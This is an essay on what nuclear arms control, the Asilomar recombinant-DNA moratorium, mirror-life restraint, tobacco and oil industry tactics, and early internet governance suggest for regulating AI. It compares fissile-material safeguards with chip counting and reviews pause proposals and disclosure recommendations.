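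The threshold is therefore poor evidence of how the project made its decision, but it is useful for comparison. With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths, without counting future generations. The median AI researcher puts the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 5%, which is almost 17,000 times as high. That figure is less reliable, because the researchers were guessing. The physicists had an equation, and they either knew each term or could exaggerate it to be safe. An AI company has no such equation, so it could not show that it had kept the risk below three in a million.

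A few scientists and officials assessed the danger in secret, on behalf of everyone on Earth. AI Impacts says the public knew nothing about it until many years later, but Bethe's article mentions "much public discussion" in March 1946. That was still too late to affect the first test. That same month Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate in physics, objected to plans for an underwater test. He wrote that to an outsider the case for "running even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe appears exceedingly weak". He feared the explosion less than what the public would do to science if it learned that physicists had taken such a risk on flimsy evidence.

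The physicists also checked their own project. In 2000, after a similar scare about a particle collider, the physicist Adrian Kent proposed that scientists agree on acceptable risks well in advance and involve experts with no stake in the experiment. AI companies' safety frameworks partly follow the first recommendation, since they set thresholds before a model exists, but not the second, because each company sets its own thresholds.

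### The Baruch Plan

By the end of the war Szilard no longer thought secrecy could last. CERN Courier recounts that he and James Franck, a colleague in Chicago, were among the scientists who warned policymakers that many countries could make bombs once they had the right material. They wanted to put that material under international control, an obvious choice because it was so hard to make. By Ord's account, separating out the uranium that works in a bomb took about 60% of the Manhattan Project's budget.

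In March 1946 an American committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control the world's uranium mines and run every plant able to make material for bombs. Countries could do safer work, such as research with small reactors, under licence. Banning countries from running enrichment plants would have made inspection easier, because inspectors who found one would not have had to prove what it was for.

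Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented an amended version to the United Nations in June. He added punishments for violators that no great power could veto. The United States would give up its own bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries ban and destroy the bombs first and discuss controls afterward. A UN commission approved Baruch's plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without Soviet participation. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

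Zaidi and Dafoe, whose study Hatz summarises, blame the failure on growing Cold War tension, governments' unwillingness to give up sovereignty, excessive secrecy and political manoeuvring in Washington. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose study Hatz also reviews, stress fairness. Soviet leaders thought the plan would make America's lead permanent, since they would have to stop their own work and admit inspectors while the Americans still had bombs and knew how to make more.

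Better terms would probably not have been enough. Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb, ten months before Baruch spoke. But the warning about fairness matters for AI. If American companies and officials propose to freeze AI at a level that America has reached and China has not, Chinese officials will have the same reason to refuse, even if the proposal is sincere.

Zaidi and Dafoe also find it encouraging that, between 1944 and 1951, the shock of the bomb led powerful people to take seriously ideas that would normally have sounded naive, including giving up a monopoly on the most powerful weapon ever built. Such periods are short, so it helps to have a detailed plan ready before one begins.

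### What the inspectors count

The agreements that followed were less ambitious. In 1953 President Eisenhower proposed an agency to promote peaceful nuclear technology and keep it from spreading weapons. Röhrlich notes that Eisenhower also wanted to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks, and to draw attention away from its military uses. The agency, the IAEA, opened in 1957. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept the agency's inspections. In return, the five countries that had tested bombs by then promise to share peaceful technology and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

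The agency does something close to auditing, whereas Baruch's authority would have owned the world's uranium. The agency's inspection system, which it calls safeguards, typically works as follows.

1. The government declares what nuclear material it has and where, and gives the agency the design of each plant. Inspectors visit to check that the building matches the drawings.
2. The plant's operator records all the material that arrives, leaves or changes form, and the government passes these records to the agency.
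3. Inspectors count the containers, weigh some of them, measure their radiation and send small samples to a laboratory.
4. Between visits, cameras and tamper-proof seals show whether anyone has moved or opened anything.
5. The operator regularly takes stock of the whole plant, and inspectors calculate the material unaccounted for: opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock.
6. If the government cannot explain a discrepancy, the agency's staff report it to a board of 35 countries, which can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

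The International Atomic Energy Agency tries to detect the loss of roughly enough material for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Measuring the material is not always enough. If a plant handles eight tonnes of plutonium a year and can measure it only to within 1%, up to 80 kilograms could go missing without the records revealing it. The agency uses cameras and seals partly for this reason.

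Inspectors also have to know where to look. Iraq accepted regular inspections in the 1980s while it ran a secret weapons programme elsewhere, which the agency uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Since 1997 many countries have agreed to let inspectors visit more places and wipe surfaces for traces of undeclared work. In North Korea, inspectors did find evidence of undeclared work, but the countries they warned could not agree on a way to stop it. Samples showed in 1992 that North Korea had produced plutonium more often than it admitted. It refused to let inspectors see more, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

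Even so, the results are better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty is not the only cause, because American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan also gave those countries less reason to build their own. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the treaty became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other and both gained from stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. They doubt that the leading AI powers will reach a similar agreement until those powers share an idea of what stability would mean for AI.

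### What 43 studies take from nuclear history

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for governing AI. She was left with 43 after excluding works that mention the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, and works that make no recommendation for AI.

Some works study the 1940s, as Ord and Grace do. Others borrow from military strategy. Dan Hendrycks and co-authors adapt mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither superpower would attack because both would be destroyed. In their version, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, each country refrains from rushing to build superintelligence because its rivals could sabotage its data centres. Several authors propose treaties or agencies. "Chips for Peace", named after Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, proposes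 that member countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and keep essential hardware from countries that don't join. The remaining works look at nuclear power stations, whose operators must show a regulator that they have kept risks below a set level before they may run a reactor. Hatz finds these authors the most optimistic, because they can copy rules that already work within one country.

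Critics object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. Software is harder to detect than uranium and changes faster than institutions can respond. Private companies lead AI development, and experts disagree about the danger, whereas everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima. Röhrlich thinks the last contrast is too simple. Several people who shaped the early nuclear order believed they could not stop the weapons from spreading, and countries took more than a decade after Hiroshima to set up the first international nuclear authority.

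Hatz accepts most of the objections but thinks they overlook the comparison's purpose. It gives researchers precise terms for describing rivalry, even where AI rivalry works differently. It can help them avoid a bad plan, and the differences are useful here because they show why an "IAEA for AI" would fail. The comparison also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, since serious governments once considered something just as bold.

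The first two uses are convincing, but the third can also work against the people who hope to benefit from it. Hatz mentions proposals for a government AI effort modelled on the Manhattan Project. That precedent makes a crash programme to build superintelligence respectable, just as Baruch's plan makes international control respectable. Her review also cannot show how often the comparison misleads, because she selected works by people who already thought nuclear history offered lessons.

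### Counting chips instead of plutonium

Many of these authors want to control AI chips the way inspectors control fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction. Chips are physical objects, and a handful of companies make the most advanced ones. An inspector could compare the manufacturers' sales records with the chips in each data centre, much as the IAEA compares a nuclear plant's records with its stock of material. Mauricio Baker, who studied nuclear arms control for one of the reviewed works, argues that checking compliance with an AI treaty could be about as manageable as it was with past nuclear treaties, if countries focus on chips and develop the methods in advance.

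| | Fissile material | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Why it is hard to obtain | Enrichment plants and reactors are large and expensive | Very few companies can make the most advanced chips |
| How inspectors might find a hidden stock | Radiation and chemical traces | No radiation, but large data centres use a lot of power |
| Amount that matters | A few kilograms, and this changes little | Many thousands of chips, and fewer as methods improve |
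| What it produces | A bomb | A model file that anyone with access can copy |
| Usual owner | Governments and power companies | Technology companies |

Inspectors can test a sample of uranium to learn how far it has been enriched, but a chip used to train a forbidden model looks the same as one used to answer customers' questions. Besides counting chips, inspectors would need records of what the chips had computed, which companies treat as trade secrets.

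A deeper problem is that AI models can be copied. The IAEA's calculation works because removing plutonium from a plant reduces the stock there. If somebody steals a copy of a model file, the original is still there. Running the copy also takes far fewer chips than training the model did. Sastry and colleagues, who made the most detailed case for controlling AI hardware, concede that this has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine such controls. Counting chips could therefore help slow the training of new models, but it would do little about models that already exist.

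Private ownership is less of an obstacle than critics suggest. Private companies own many of the world's nuclear power stations, and their governments make them keep records and admit inspectors. Which countries have to accept inspection matters more. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would have to cover the United States and China, the two countries furthest ahead in AI. A closer model is the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their medium-range missiles and let each other's inspectors watch. It lasted until 2019. Alan Hickey, whom Hatz also reviews, concludes from this treaty that AI developers should make permitted systems easier to tell apart from restricted ones, so that inspectors can check compliance.

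Röhrlich argues that most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons have been disputes about where peaceful use ends and dangerous use begins. The argument is a reply to people who reject the comparison with AI, often because they think this line is clear for nuclear technology and not for AI. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to about 4% for a power station or to 90% for a bomb, and Iran and Western governments have disputed for more than twenty years how much enrichment counts as peaceful. Diplomats, lawyers and engineers had to negotiate the limits, and governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones. Legislators have begun to work out similar limits for AI by setting thresholds for training compute.

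## What do biologists' pauses on their own research suggest?

In 1974 molecular biologists asked one another to stop doing certain experiments, and as far as anyone knows every laboratory complied. This was a harder request than keeping uranium research secret, which physicists could not all agree to do in 1939.

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from a virus that causes cancer in animals to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He planned to put this combination, known as recombinant DNA, back into the bacterium. His student Janet Mertz described the plan on a course, and one of the teachers, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to warn him that the bacterium might escape and carry cancer genes into people's intestines. Grace (2015) recounts in *The Asilomar Conference* that Berg was annoyed and could hardly believe the warning, but he asked his colleagues'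 opinion and then put the experiment on hold.

Berg's technique took rare skill. In a June 1973 talk, the biochemist Herbert Boyer described a much easier one that could join DNA from any two organisms. Berg later said that such work could now be a high-school experiment. The scientists who heard Boyer's talk voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the danger, and the Academy appointed a committee led by Berg.

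In July 1974 the committee published a letter asking biologists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment until an international conference could assess the risks. One was giving bacteria new genes for toxins or for resistance to antibiotics. The other was putting DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, into bacteria. The committee kept the list short partly so that people would accept it.

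### Four days at Asilomar

About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, where AAAI's panel on the future of AI would meet 34 years later. They had very little data on the risks. Some argued from evolution that bacteria with artificial combinations of genes would compete poorly with natural ones. Others imagined disasters, such as gut bacteria that made botulinum toxin. Before the meeting, the biologist Allan Campbell had considered what might happen if genes for fixing nitrogen spread to new species. He thought a catastrophe extremely unlikely, but the possibility seemed to him more significant than a few thousand extra cancer deaths.

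Most of the people who called for the moratorium did not expect a disaster. According to AI Impacts, Berg said in 2015 that the committee privately believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", but that "nobody could say zero risk". Berg and two other participants noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe and other people's were dangerous. Pollack, who had raised the alarm, admitted that he would probably have explained the danger away if the work had been his. AI company founders who trust themselves more than their rivals may be making the same mistake.

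The organisers doubted that the meeting would agree on anything. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor, explained what courts might do to scientists and universities if somebody got hurt. His talk frightened the audience and made them keener to agree on rules. The organisers had meant to issue their recommendations without a vote, but the participants insisted on one and approved the recommendations by a large majority. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, voted against them, although he had signed the 1974 letter.

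The recommendations set four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk of the experiment. Physical containment ranged from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories with airlocks. Biological containment meant using bacteria so weakened that they should die outside the laboratory. Riskier experiments needed a more secure laboratory, weaker bacteria or both. The participants decided that nobody should yet do the riskiest experiments, such as those with highly dangerous pathogens.

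In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American biology, turned the recommendations into guidelines that scientists had to follow to receive its grants. Researchers then made huge numbers of recombinant organisms without serious harm. They also learned that bacteria in nature constantly take up foreign DNA, so the artificial mixtures were less novel than they had seemed. The NIH revised its guidelines nearly 30 times, and after 20 years most of the experiments were unregulated.

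The NIH relaxed its rules because the evidence showed that the work was safer than people had feared. In 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, but its reason was that its competitors would carry on.

The danger turned out to be close to nil, so the case can't show that the precautions would have worked. The weakened *E. coli* was hardier than its designers thought. Grace also points out that halving the rate of accidents helps much less when a single accident could ruin everything. If an organism that only causes stomach aches escapes once a month, laboratories that halve the rate of escapes also halve the number of stomach aches. If the organism can destroy civilisation, the same improvement delays the disaster by about a month.

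### Why everyone complied

The field was small, and the people who signed the 1974 letter were leaders in it. They were giving up experiments they could have done themselves, so their colleagues could not accuse them of holding back rivals.

The NIH's power over grants, a common explanation for why biologists complied, accounts for their obedience to the later guidelines better than their obedience to the moratorium, which nobody enforced. They may still have followed the moratorium because they expected the NIH or Congress to step in if they didn't. They probably also followed it because academic biologists gain from an experiment mainly by publishing it, and publishing a forbidden one would have revealed the violation.

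The danger also extended to the participants' own laboratories. Laboratory workers would have been among the first people infected, and after Dworkin's talk the participants could imagine the lawsuits as well.

Biologists gave up little in the halt because it covered only a few kinds of experiment and was due to end with the conference, seven months after the letter. Nobody knows whether they would have accepted a longer one. Grace thinks they could have tightened the rules somewhat if the experiments had looked more dangerous, but she is unsure whether they would have shut down a large part of their science. Some participants opposed any restriction on research as a matter of principle.

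Few companies were involved in 1975. Berg believes that when Congress later considered restricting the research, the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in a ban. But the companies that then entered the field followed the NIH guidelines more strictly than most universities did, even though the guidelines weren't mandatory for companies. They had more money to spend on safety and strong incentives to comply. Commercial interests seem to have made it harder to stop the research without making it harder to add precautions.

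### Who was missing from the meeting

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the conference by ruling out discussion of biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans. He and Berg thought the meeting succeeded because it kept to scientific questions. The historian Sheldon Krimsky argued that the participants had considered only the experiments they wanted to do and had ignored what companies or armies might do with the technique.

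The participants also stood to gain if the research continued, and hardly anyone there could speak for the public. Twelve journalists attended, but experts in public health and the environment were largely absent. When one working group disagreed with the recommendations, the organisers would not publish its view at length. Krimsky suspects they feared that visible disagreement would encourage outsiders to take control. Rogers, who covered the meeting as a reporter, likewise remembers an unspoken fear that Congress would write heavier rules if the scientists did not write their own (*We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, 2023).

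Some outsiders did get a say afterwards. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, the mayor warned of "monsters" and the city council halted some of the research. The council appointed a review board made up mostly of non-scientists, who questioned experts for months and then let the work go ahead with a few extra precautions. This small example counts against the idea that the public would simply have panicked.

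The questions that Baltimore ruled out came up again later. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) describes a reunion at Asilomar in 2000, where participants agreed that the original approach no longer suited biology because opinions had polarised and commercial interests had grown. In 2015 Berg helped organise another meeting, on editing the genes of human embryos. Lawyers and ethicists took part, and the group urged caution. In 2018 it emerged that He Jiankui, a scientist in China, had edited embryos anyway and that twin girls had been born.

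### The Asilomar AI Principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers, entrepreneurs and scholars from other fields to Asilomar. They produced 23 voluntary principles on research, ethics and longer-term issues, which thousands of people have since signed. One principle is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. The principles did not define what counts as cutting corners, whereas the biologists had specified what kind of laboratory each kind of bacteria needed. No funder made following the AI principles a condition of funding.

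Blue and Hogan accuse the institute of using the biologists' prestige while copying their faults. They say the conference promoted longtermism (the view that protecting people in the distant future should be a leading moral concern), shut out the public, and helped companies control how governments regulate AI.

The charge about the public is the most convincing. The conference was by invitation only, and Blue and Hogan found that leading critics of AI's present harms, such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini, neither attended nor signed the principles. This may have affected the principles themselves. The one on privacy, for example, covers data that people generate but not data that others collect about them.

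Blue and Hogan's argument about longtermism is weaker. A person who fears that AI will kill everyone has reason to worry about people alive today, even without a theory about the distant future. They also contrast the speculation about AI with the biologists' attention to risks that experts understood. But the biologists often called their own fears speculative, and many lacked training in infectious disease.

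In 2008 Berg warned, in a passage Blue and Hogan quote, that publicly funded scientists should agree on rules with the public as early as possible, because once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late". Corporate scientists were already working on AI by 2017, when Google owned DeepMind.

### The six-month pause that nobody took

On 22 March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted developers to use the time to agree on safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

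No leading developer paused. That December, Google announced what it called its most capable model yet. Critics of AI's present harms also objected to the letter. Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues wrote that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerated what the systems could do and drew attention away from the companies responsible for them.

| What helped in 1974 | Did AI have it in 2023? |
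|---|---|
| Few laboratories | Partly. Only a handful of companies could train a model beyond GPT-4, but many more were trying to catch up. |
| One main funder | No. Investors and large technology companies paid, and wanted a return. |
| Danger to the researchers themselves | No. A programmer training a model ran no more risk than anyone else. |
| A short halt with a clear end | Partly. The signatories named six months as a minimum but did not fix a meeting or a test that would end the pause. |
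| Little commerce | No. ChatGPT had just started a commercial race. |

Berg's committee asked colleagues to join them in stopping, whereas most of the people who signed the 2023 letter were not training such models themselves. The employees of frontier companies who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 were closer to Berg's position, but they asked for the means to slow down without promising to do so.

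Governments could replace some of the missing conditions. No funder has the power over AI companies that the NIH had over biologists, but the companies all need advanced chips, and a government that controlled the supply could attach conditions to it. Legislators could also make developers liable for the damage their models cause, which might worry executives as Dworkin's talk worried the biologists. Commercial pressure is harder to overcome, because a company that pauses alone may lose customers for good, while a biologist who waited seven months could still do the experiment afterwards.

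Rogers thinks there may be plenty of time. Genetics turned out to be far more complicated than people expected in 1975, and he suspects AI will too. He thinks a machine would need consciousness before it could ignore its makers' wishes and threaten humanity. But Norbert Wiener's bottle factory could ruin its owner without being conscious, and since Rogers wrote, AI has mostly advanced faster than forecasters expected.

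### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, which covers one of the subjects that Baltimore had ruled out, came into force a month after the Asilomar meeting. Its members promise never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Unlike the treaty on nuclear weapons, the convention does not provide for inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto any action against itself.

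The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the Convention and then broke it with a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The programme, partly hidden inside a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. Its scientists also engineered bacteria to resist antibiotics, which Berg's committee had asked biologists not to do. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and foreign governments could not prove otherwise. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the programme, and in 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it had existed.

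Former members of the programme have said they assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected that belief, but they would have been difficult, because a tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow anthrax, and a country can destroy its stock and regrow it from a single vial. In 2001 the United States rejected a draft agreement on inspections, arguing that they would fail to catch cheats and expose companies' secrets. People who want to verify an AI treaty will face both objections, since a model, like a stock of bacteria, is easy to restore from a single copy.

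Biologists kept their moratorium without inspectors because their work was open and they would have gained little by cheating. But a weapons programme is useful even if nobody publishes anything about it, and so is a more capable AI model that a company keeps for its own use.

### Mirror-image bacteria

On 12 December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, which do not yet exist. Many molecules come in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, and life on Earth generally uses only one form of each. For example, all known organisms have right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed.

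Immune systems, antibiotics and the viruses that prey on bacteria all depend on the shapes of molecules, so they might not work against bacteria built from mirror-image molecules. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) describes the fear that such bacteria could spread through people, crops and wildlife with little to stop them. Most food has the wrong handedness for these bacteria, but The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* gives scientists' reasons for thinking they might not starve: some usable nutrients exist, a lack of predators might make up for the shortage, and somebody could engineer the bacteria to eat more.

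The scientists supported their article with a 299-page technical report. They asked researchers not to make mirror bacteria even in the most secure laboratory, and asked funders not to pay for it. Ruslan Medzhitov, a Yale immunologist who co-wrote the report, told AAI (2025), the American immunologists' association, that an accidental escape "could be devastating for the entire world". Some of his co-authors had once worked towards mirror life, so, like Berg's committee, they were giving up research of their own.

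So far the pause seems to be holding. Ireland reported in July 2026 that no group was known to be working on a mirror organism, although the European Union, the United States and China had all funded such projects, some as late as 2019. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) is less reassuring and notes that some laboratories have named a living mirror cell as their goal. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) confirmed in November that nobody had made one.

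The restraint is still mostly voluntary, and no country seems to have passed a law against mirror life. According to ECOticias, UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells, and two American funders have said they will not pay for mirror organisms. Refusing money could work, because the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that the work would need extensive investment over more than ten years. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct as a step towards government action.

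Biologists disagree about which work on mirror life should be forbidden. Mirror versions of single molecules could make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* rates their risks as low. But chemists have already made mirror enzymes that copy mirror genetic material, and each advance makes a whole mirror cell easier to build. The board wants a global forum to set "red lines" well before anybody can build one.

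Kalra and colleagues think waiting for evidence would be a mistake, because there may be few warning signs and containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument about superintelligence in 2008. Many biologists accepted this argument for mirror life within months, before any animal had been infected, so a profession can act on a risk before it has harmed anyone.

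It helped that the biologists had little to lose. Drug companies want mirror molecules, but hardly anyone needs a living mirror bacterium, and a country that made one first would be in as much danger as everyone else. Kalra and colleagues therefore advise the United States to renounce mirror life even if it suspects others of pursuing it. American officials give the opposite advice about AI because they think the country that develops it first will be safer. AI developers also earn money from each more capable model, so they have no comparable research that they could give up without losing much revenue.

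Most estimates put the ability to build a mirror organism 10 to 30 years away. An online essay published with the 2024 warning, *biological risk from the mirror world*, put it decades away at the current pace, but possibly sooner if AI or another technology greatly sped up biological research.

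## What do tobacco, the internet and encryption suggest about regulating a profitable technology?

Biologists could renounce mirror bacteria partly because nobody was selling them. Companies are already selling AI while governments decide how to regulate it, as happened with cigarettes, oil, internet access and encryption software.

### Asking for more research

In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette company R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 scientific papers and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy, prolonged smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954 Reynolds and several competitors placed an advertisement in 448 American newspapers. The companies said they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promised to support research into the question.

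According to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*, John Hill, a public relations executive, convinced tobacco companies that it was better to support science than to shun it. The committee they set up paid for a lot of research, but little of it was about smoking. Its scientific director testified in 1960 that the committee had not studied tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. In a 1989 survey of scientists funded by the committee's successor, only one in six said their work had anything to do with smoking and health.

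A company that asks for more research sounds responsible, and there is always another study to do. In 1972 an executive at the tobacco industry's lobbying organisation described its strategy over nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it". There was less doubt inside the companies. Alan Rodgman, another Reynolds scientist, had called the evidence against cigarettes "overwhelming" in 1962. He noted that the company had left many findings unpublished, partly because they concerned substances that cause or promote cancer.

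The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later cigarette packs had to carry a warning, but only that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues describe how companies lobbied for this wording and against stronger warnings, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. The weaker federal rules then overrode the states' efforts.

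British ministers relied on voluntary agreements with the tobacco industry. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (Gilmore, Barry and Fabbri, 2025) recounts that the first, in 1972, provided for "health hints" on packs, such as "leave a long stub". Warnings did not become compulsory until 1991, and covered 6% of the pack. A 1989 planning document written for a large tobacco company shows that the industry knew voluntary agreements were ineffective and promoted them to prevent compulsory rules and gain access to ministers.

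It is hard to say how much of this delay the companies caused, since governments also earned tobacco taxes and many voters smoked. In one case, though, tactics that Philip Morris called "sand in the gears" delayed an American government assessment of second-hand smoke by two and a half years, until December 1992 (Landman and Glantz, 2009).

### What the lawsuits changed

Smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954, and for over 40 years the industry boasted that it had never lost a case, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. That changed when a lawsuit Minnesota brought in 1994 forced the companies to release millions of pages of internal documents. In 1998 the four largest companies agreed to pay 46 states $206 billion over 25 years, put documents online, and close three of the industry's research and lobbying bodies.

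The documents changed policy as well as the companies' finances. Gilmore and colleagues credit them with helping to start negotiations for a World Health Organization tobacco treaty. Article 5.3 of the treaty requires governments to protect their health policies from the industry's interests, mainly by keeping companies out of policymaking.

But the lawsuits came too late for several decades of smokers, and they didn't end the companies' resistance. In 2006 a federal court found that the companies had committed 145 acts of racketeering. They appealed for 11 years before they began publishing the corrections the court had ordered, according to *Exposing current tobacco industry lobbying, contributions, meals, and gifts* (Rotman, Ballweg and Gray, 2022). Companies outside the American settlement did not have to open their files, and *Analysis of a tobacco vector and its actions in china* notes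 that Japan Tobacco was one of them.

Fear of lawsuits also gave tobacco companies a reason to hide what they knew. *Public versus internal conceptions of addiction* quotes an internal industry memo that called the claim of nicotine addiction "the most potent weapon a prosecuting attorney can have". The companies relied on telling juries that smokers chose freely, and admitting that smokers were addicted would have undermined that defense. People who hope that liability will make AI companies careful should therefore also want compulsory disclosure.

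### What Exxon's scientists predicted

From the late 1970s, scientists at the oil company Exxon warned managers that burning fossil fuels could dangerously warm the planet. In *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023), Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes compared 16 of the company's projections, from documents dated 1977 to 2003, with the temperatures that followed. They counted a projection as accurate if it differed from the measured warming by no more than the statistical margin of error.

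Between 63% and 83% of Exxon's global warming projections were accurate. On average they predicted 0.20°C of warming per decade, about the same as academic and government forecasts. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023) also compares skill scores, on which a perfect forecast gets 100% and a forecast no better than assuming no warming gets zero. Exxon's models averaged 72%. NASA scientist James Hansen's forecasts, presented to Congress in 1988, scored between 38% and 66%.

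The company publicly exaggerated the uncertainty and disparaged climate models. Two of the three researchers have given expert help in lawsuits against oil companies, so they are not neutral, but anyone can check the old forecasts against a temperature record.

Unlike the tobacco companies, Exxon published some of its science. Five of the twelve documents that contained projections were peer-reviewed papers. Governments could also read independent scientists' forecasts, which were equally good. The main causes of delay in acting on the climate were the cost of giving up fossil fuels and campaigns that made the science look doubtful. Forcing Exxon to publish its memos might have discredited those campaigns sooner, but it would have told governments little new about the climate.

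AI companies have a bigger advantage over outside researchers than oil companies had in studying global warming. A university could build a climate model in 1980, but it cannot train a leading AI model today or examine one that a company has not released. Governments would therefore learn more from disclosure by AI companies than they would have learned from disclosure by oil companies.

### How the internet's early choices lasted

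The American government paid for the internet's early development and then let private organisations run it. In 1974 two engineers published the details of TCP/IP, the rules that let separate computer networks exchange data. The National Science Foundation, which funds American research, ran a central network in the 1980s and encouraged commercial customers to join. It stopped funding the network in 1995, and private companies took over.

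Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the think tank RAND, considers the internet perhaps the best result that a partnership led by private organisations could achieve. Officials provided money, were early customers, and left the engineers free to experiment, but they lost control as a result. For example, the engineers who set the internet's technical standards once refused an American government request to make lawful wiretapping easier, arguing that doing so would harm security and privacy.

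The internet's designers paid little attention to security because the first networks connected a small community whose members trusted one another. For example, the basic rules do not require machines to check whether the sender's address on a packet of data is genuine. Such rules are hard to change later because machines that follow the new ones must still communicate with machines that follow the old ones. Engineers published a replacement for the internet's addressing system in the 1990s, and its adoption is still incomplete.

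Vermeer connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but cannot yet see what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, changing the technology has become expensive.

Bommasani and colleagues use a different example, the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program meant to count the machines on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Morris became the first person convicted under a 1986 computer fraud law, but the authorities treated the episode as one man's offence and did not address the wider weaknesses. The worm is a good example of officials missing a warning, but a weaker example of choices that nobody could reverse, because it mostly exploited programming errors and poor passwords, which administrators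 could fix.

It is also uncertain whether a more secure internet would have been better, since strict checks on every user might have kept out the students and small companies who made it useful. Vermeer suggests that people with other perspectives might have foreseen some of the risks, but declines to say that governments should have kept more control.

### From these cases to California's recommendations

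Bommasani and colleagues wrote their report for Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047. They looked for moments when regulation could have changed what happened, and based their advice about AI on them.

| Case | What they take from it | What they recommend for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Early design choices last, and the chance to influence them passes | Assess risks and build in safety early |
| Tobacco | Companies hid research and distorted what the public knew | Make developers disclose risks and safety practices, and have outsiders check their claims |
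| Oil | Simulations predicted the harm long before it was obvious | Accept simulations and laboratory tests as evidence, and arrange independent assessments |
| Pesticides | Regulators combine fines with practical help, and review products as evidence changes | Use rewards as well as penalties |
| Seat belts | A safety rule saved lives without making cars less useful | Stop treating safety and innovation as opposites |

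They call this approach "trust but verify". They want the law to protect independent researchers as well as whistleblowers, since companies' terms of use often forbid the tests that would reveal a model's flaws. The tobacco case particularly supports protecting whistleblowers, because some of the industry's documents became public through them.

Bommasani and colleagues propose a system for reporting accidents that would be compulsory for developers and voluntary for users. They base it more on experience in aviation, medicine and computer security than on the cases in the table. They would start with a short list of harms so that important reports don't get lost among trivial ones. They also advise against using training compute alone to decide which models to regulate.

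Some people who commented on a draft objected that AI companies already publish safety reports and policies, which tobacco companies never did. Bommasani and colleagues reply that they are not accusing AI companies of the same motives, and that it is too early to know whether the companies will live up to their statements. They also cite a 2024 index of how much major developers disclose. The average score was 31% for measures to reduce risk and 15% for the effects of models once people use them.

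The choice of cases is a more serious weakness. In the three main cases, governments did too little or acted too late, and in the shorter ones regulation worked. None is about a rule that did harm, so the cases were likely to favour acting early. American policy on encryption is the obvious missing case.

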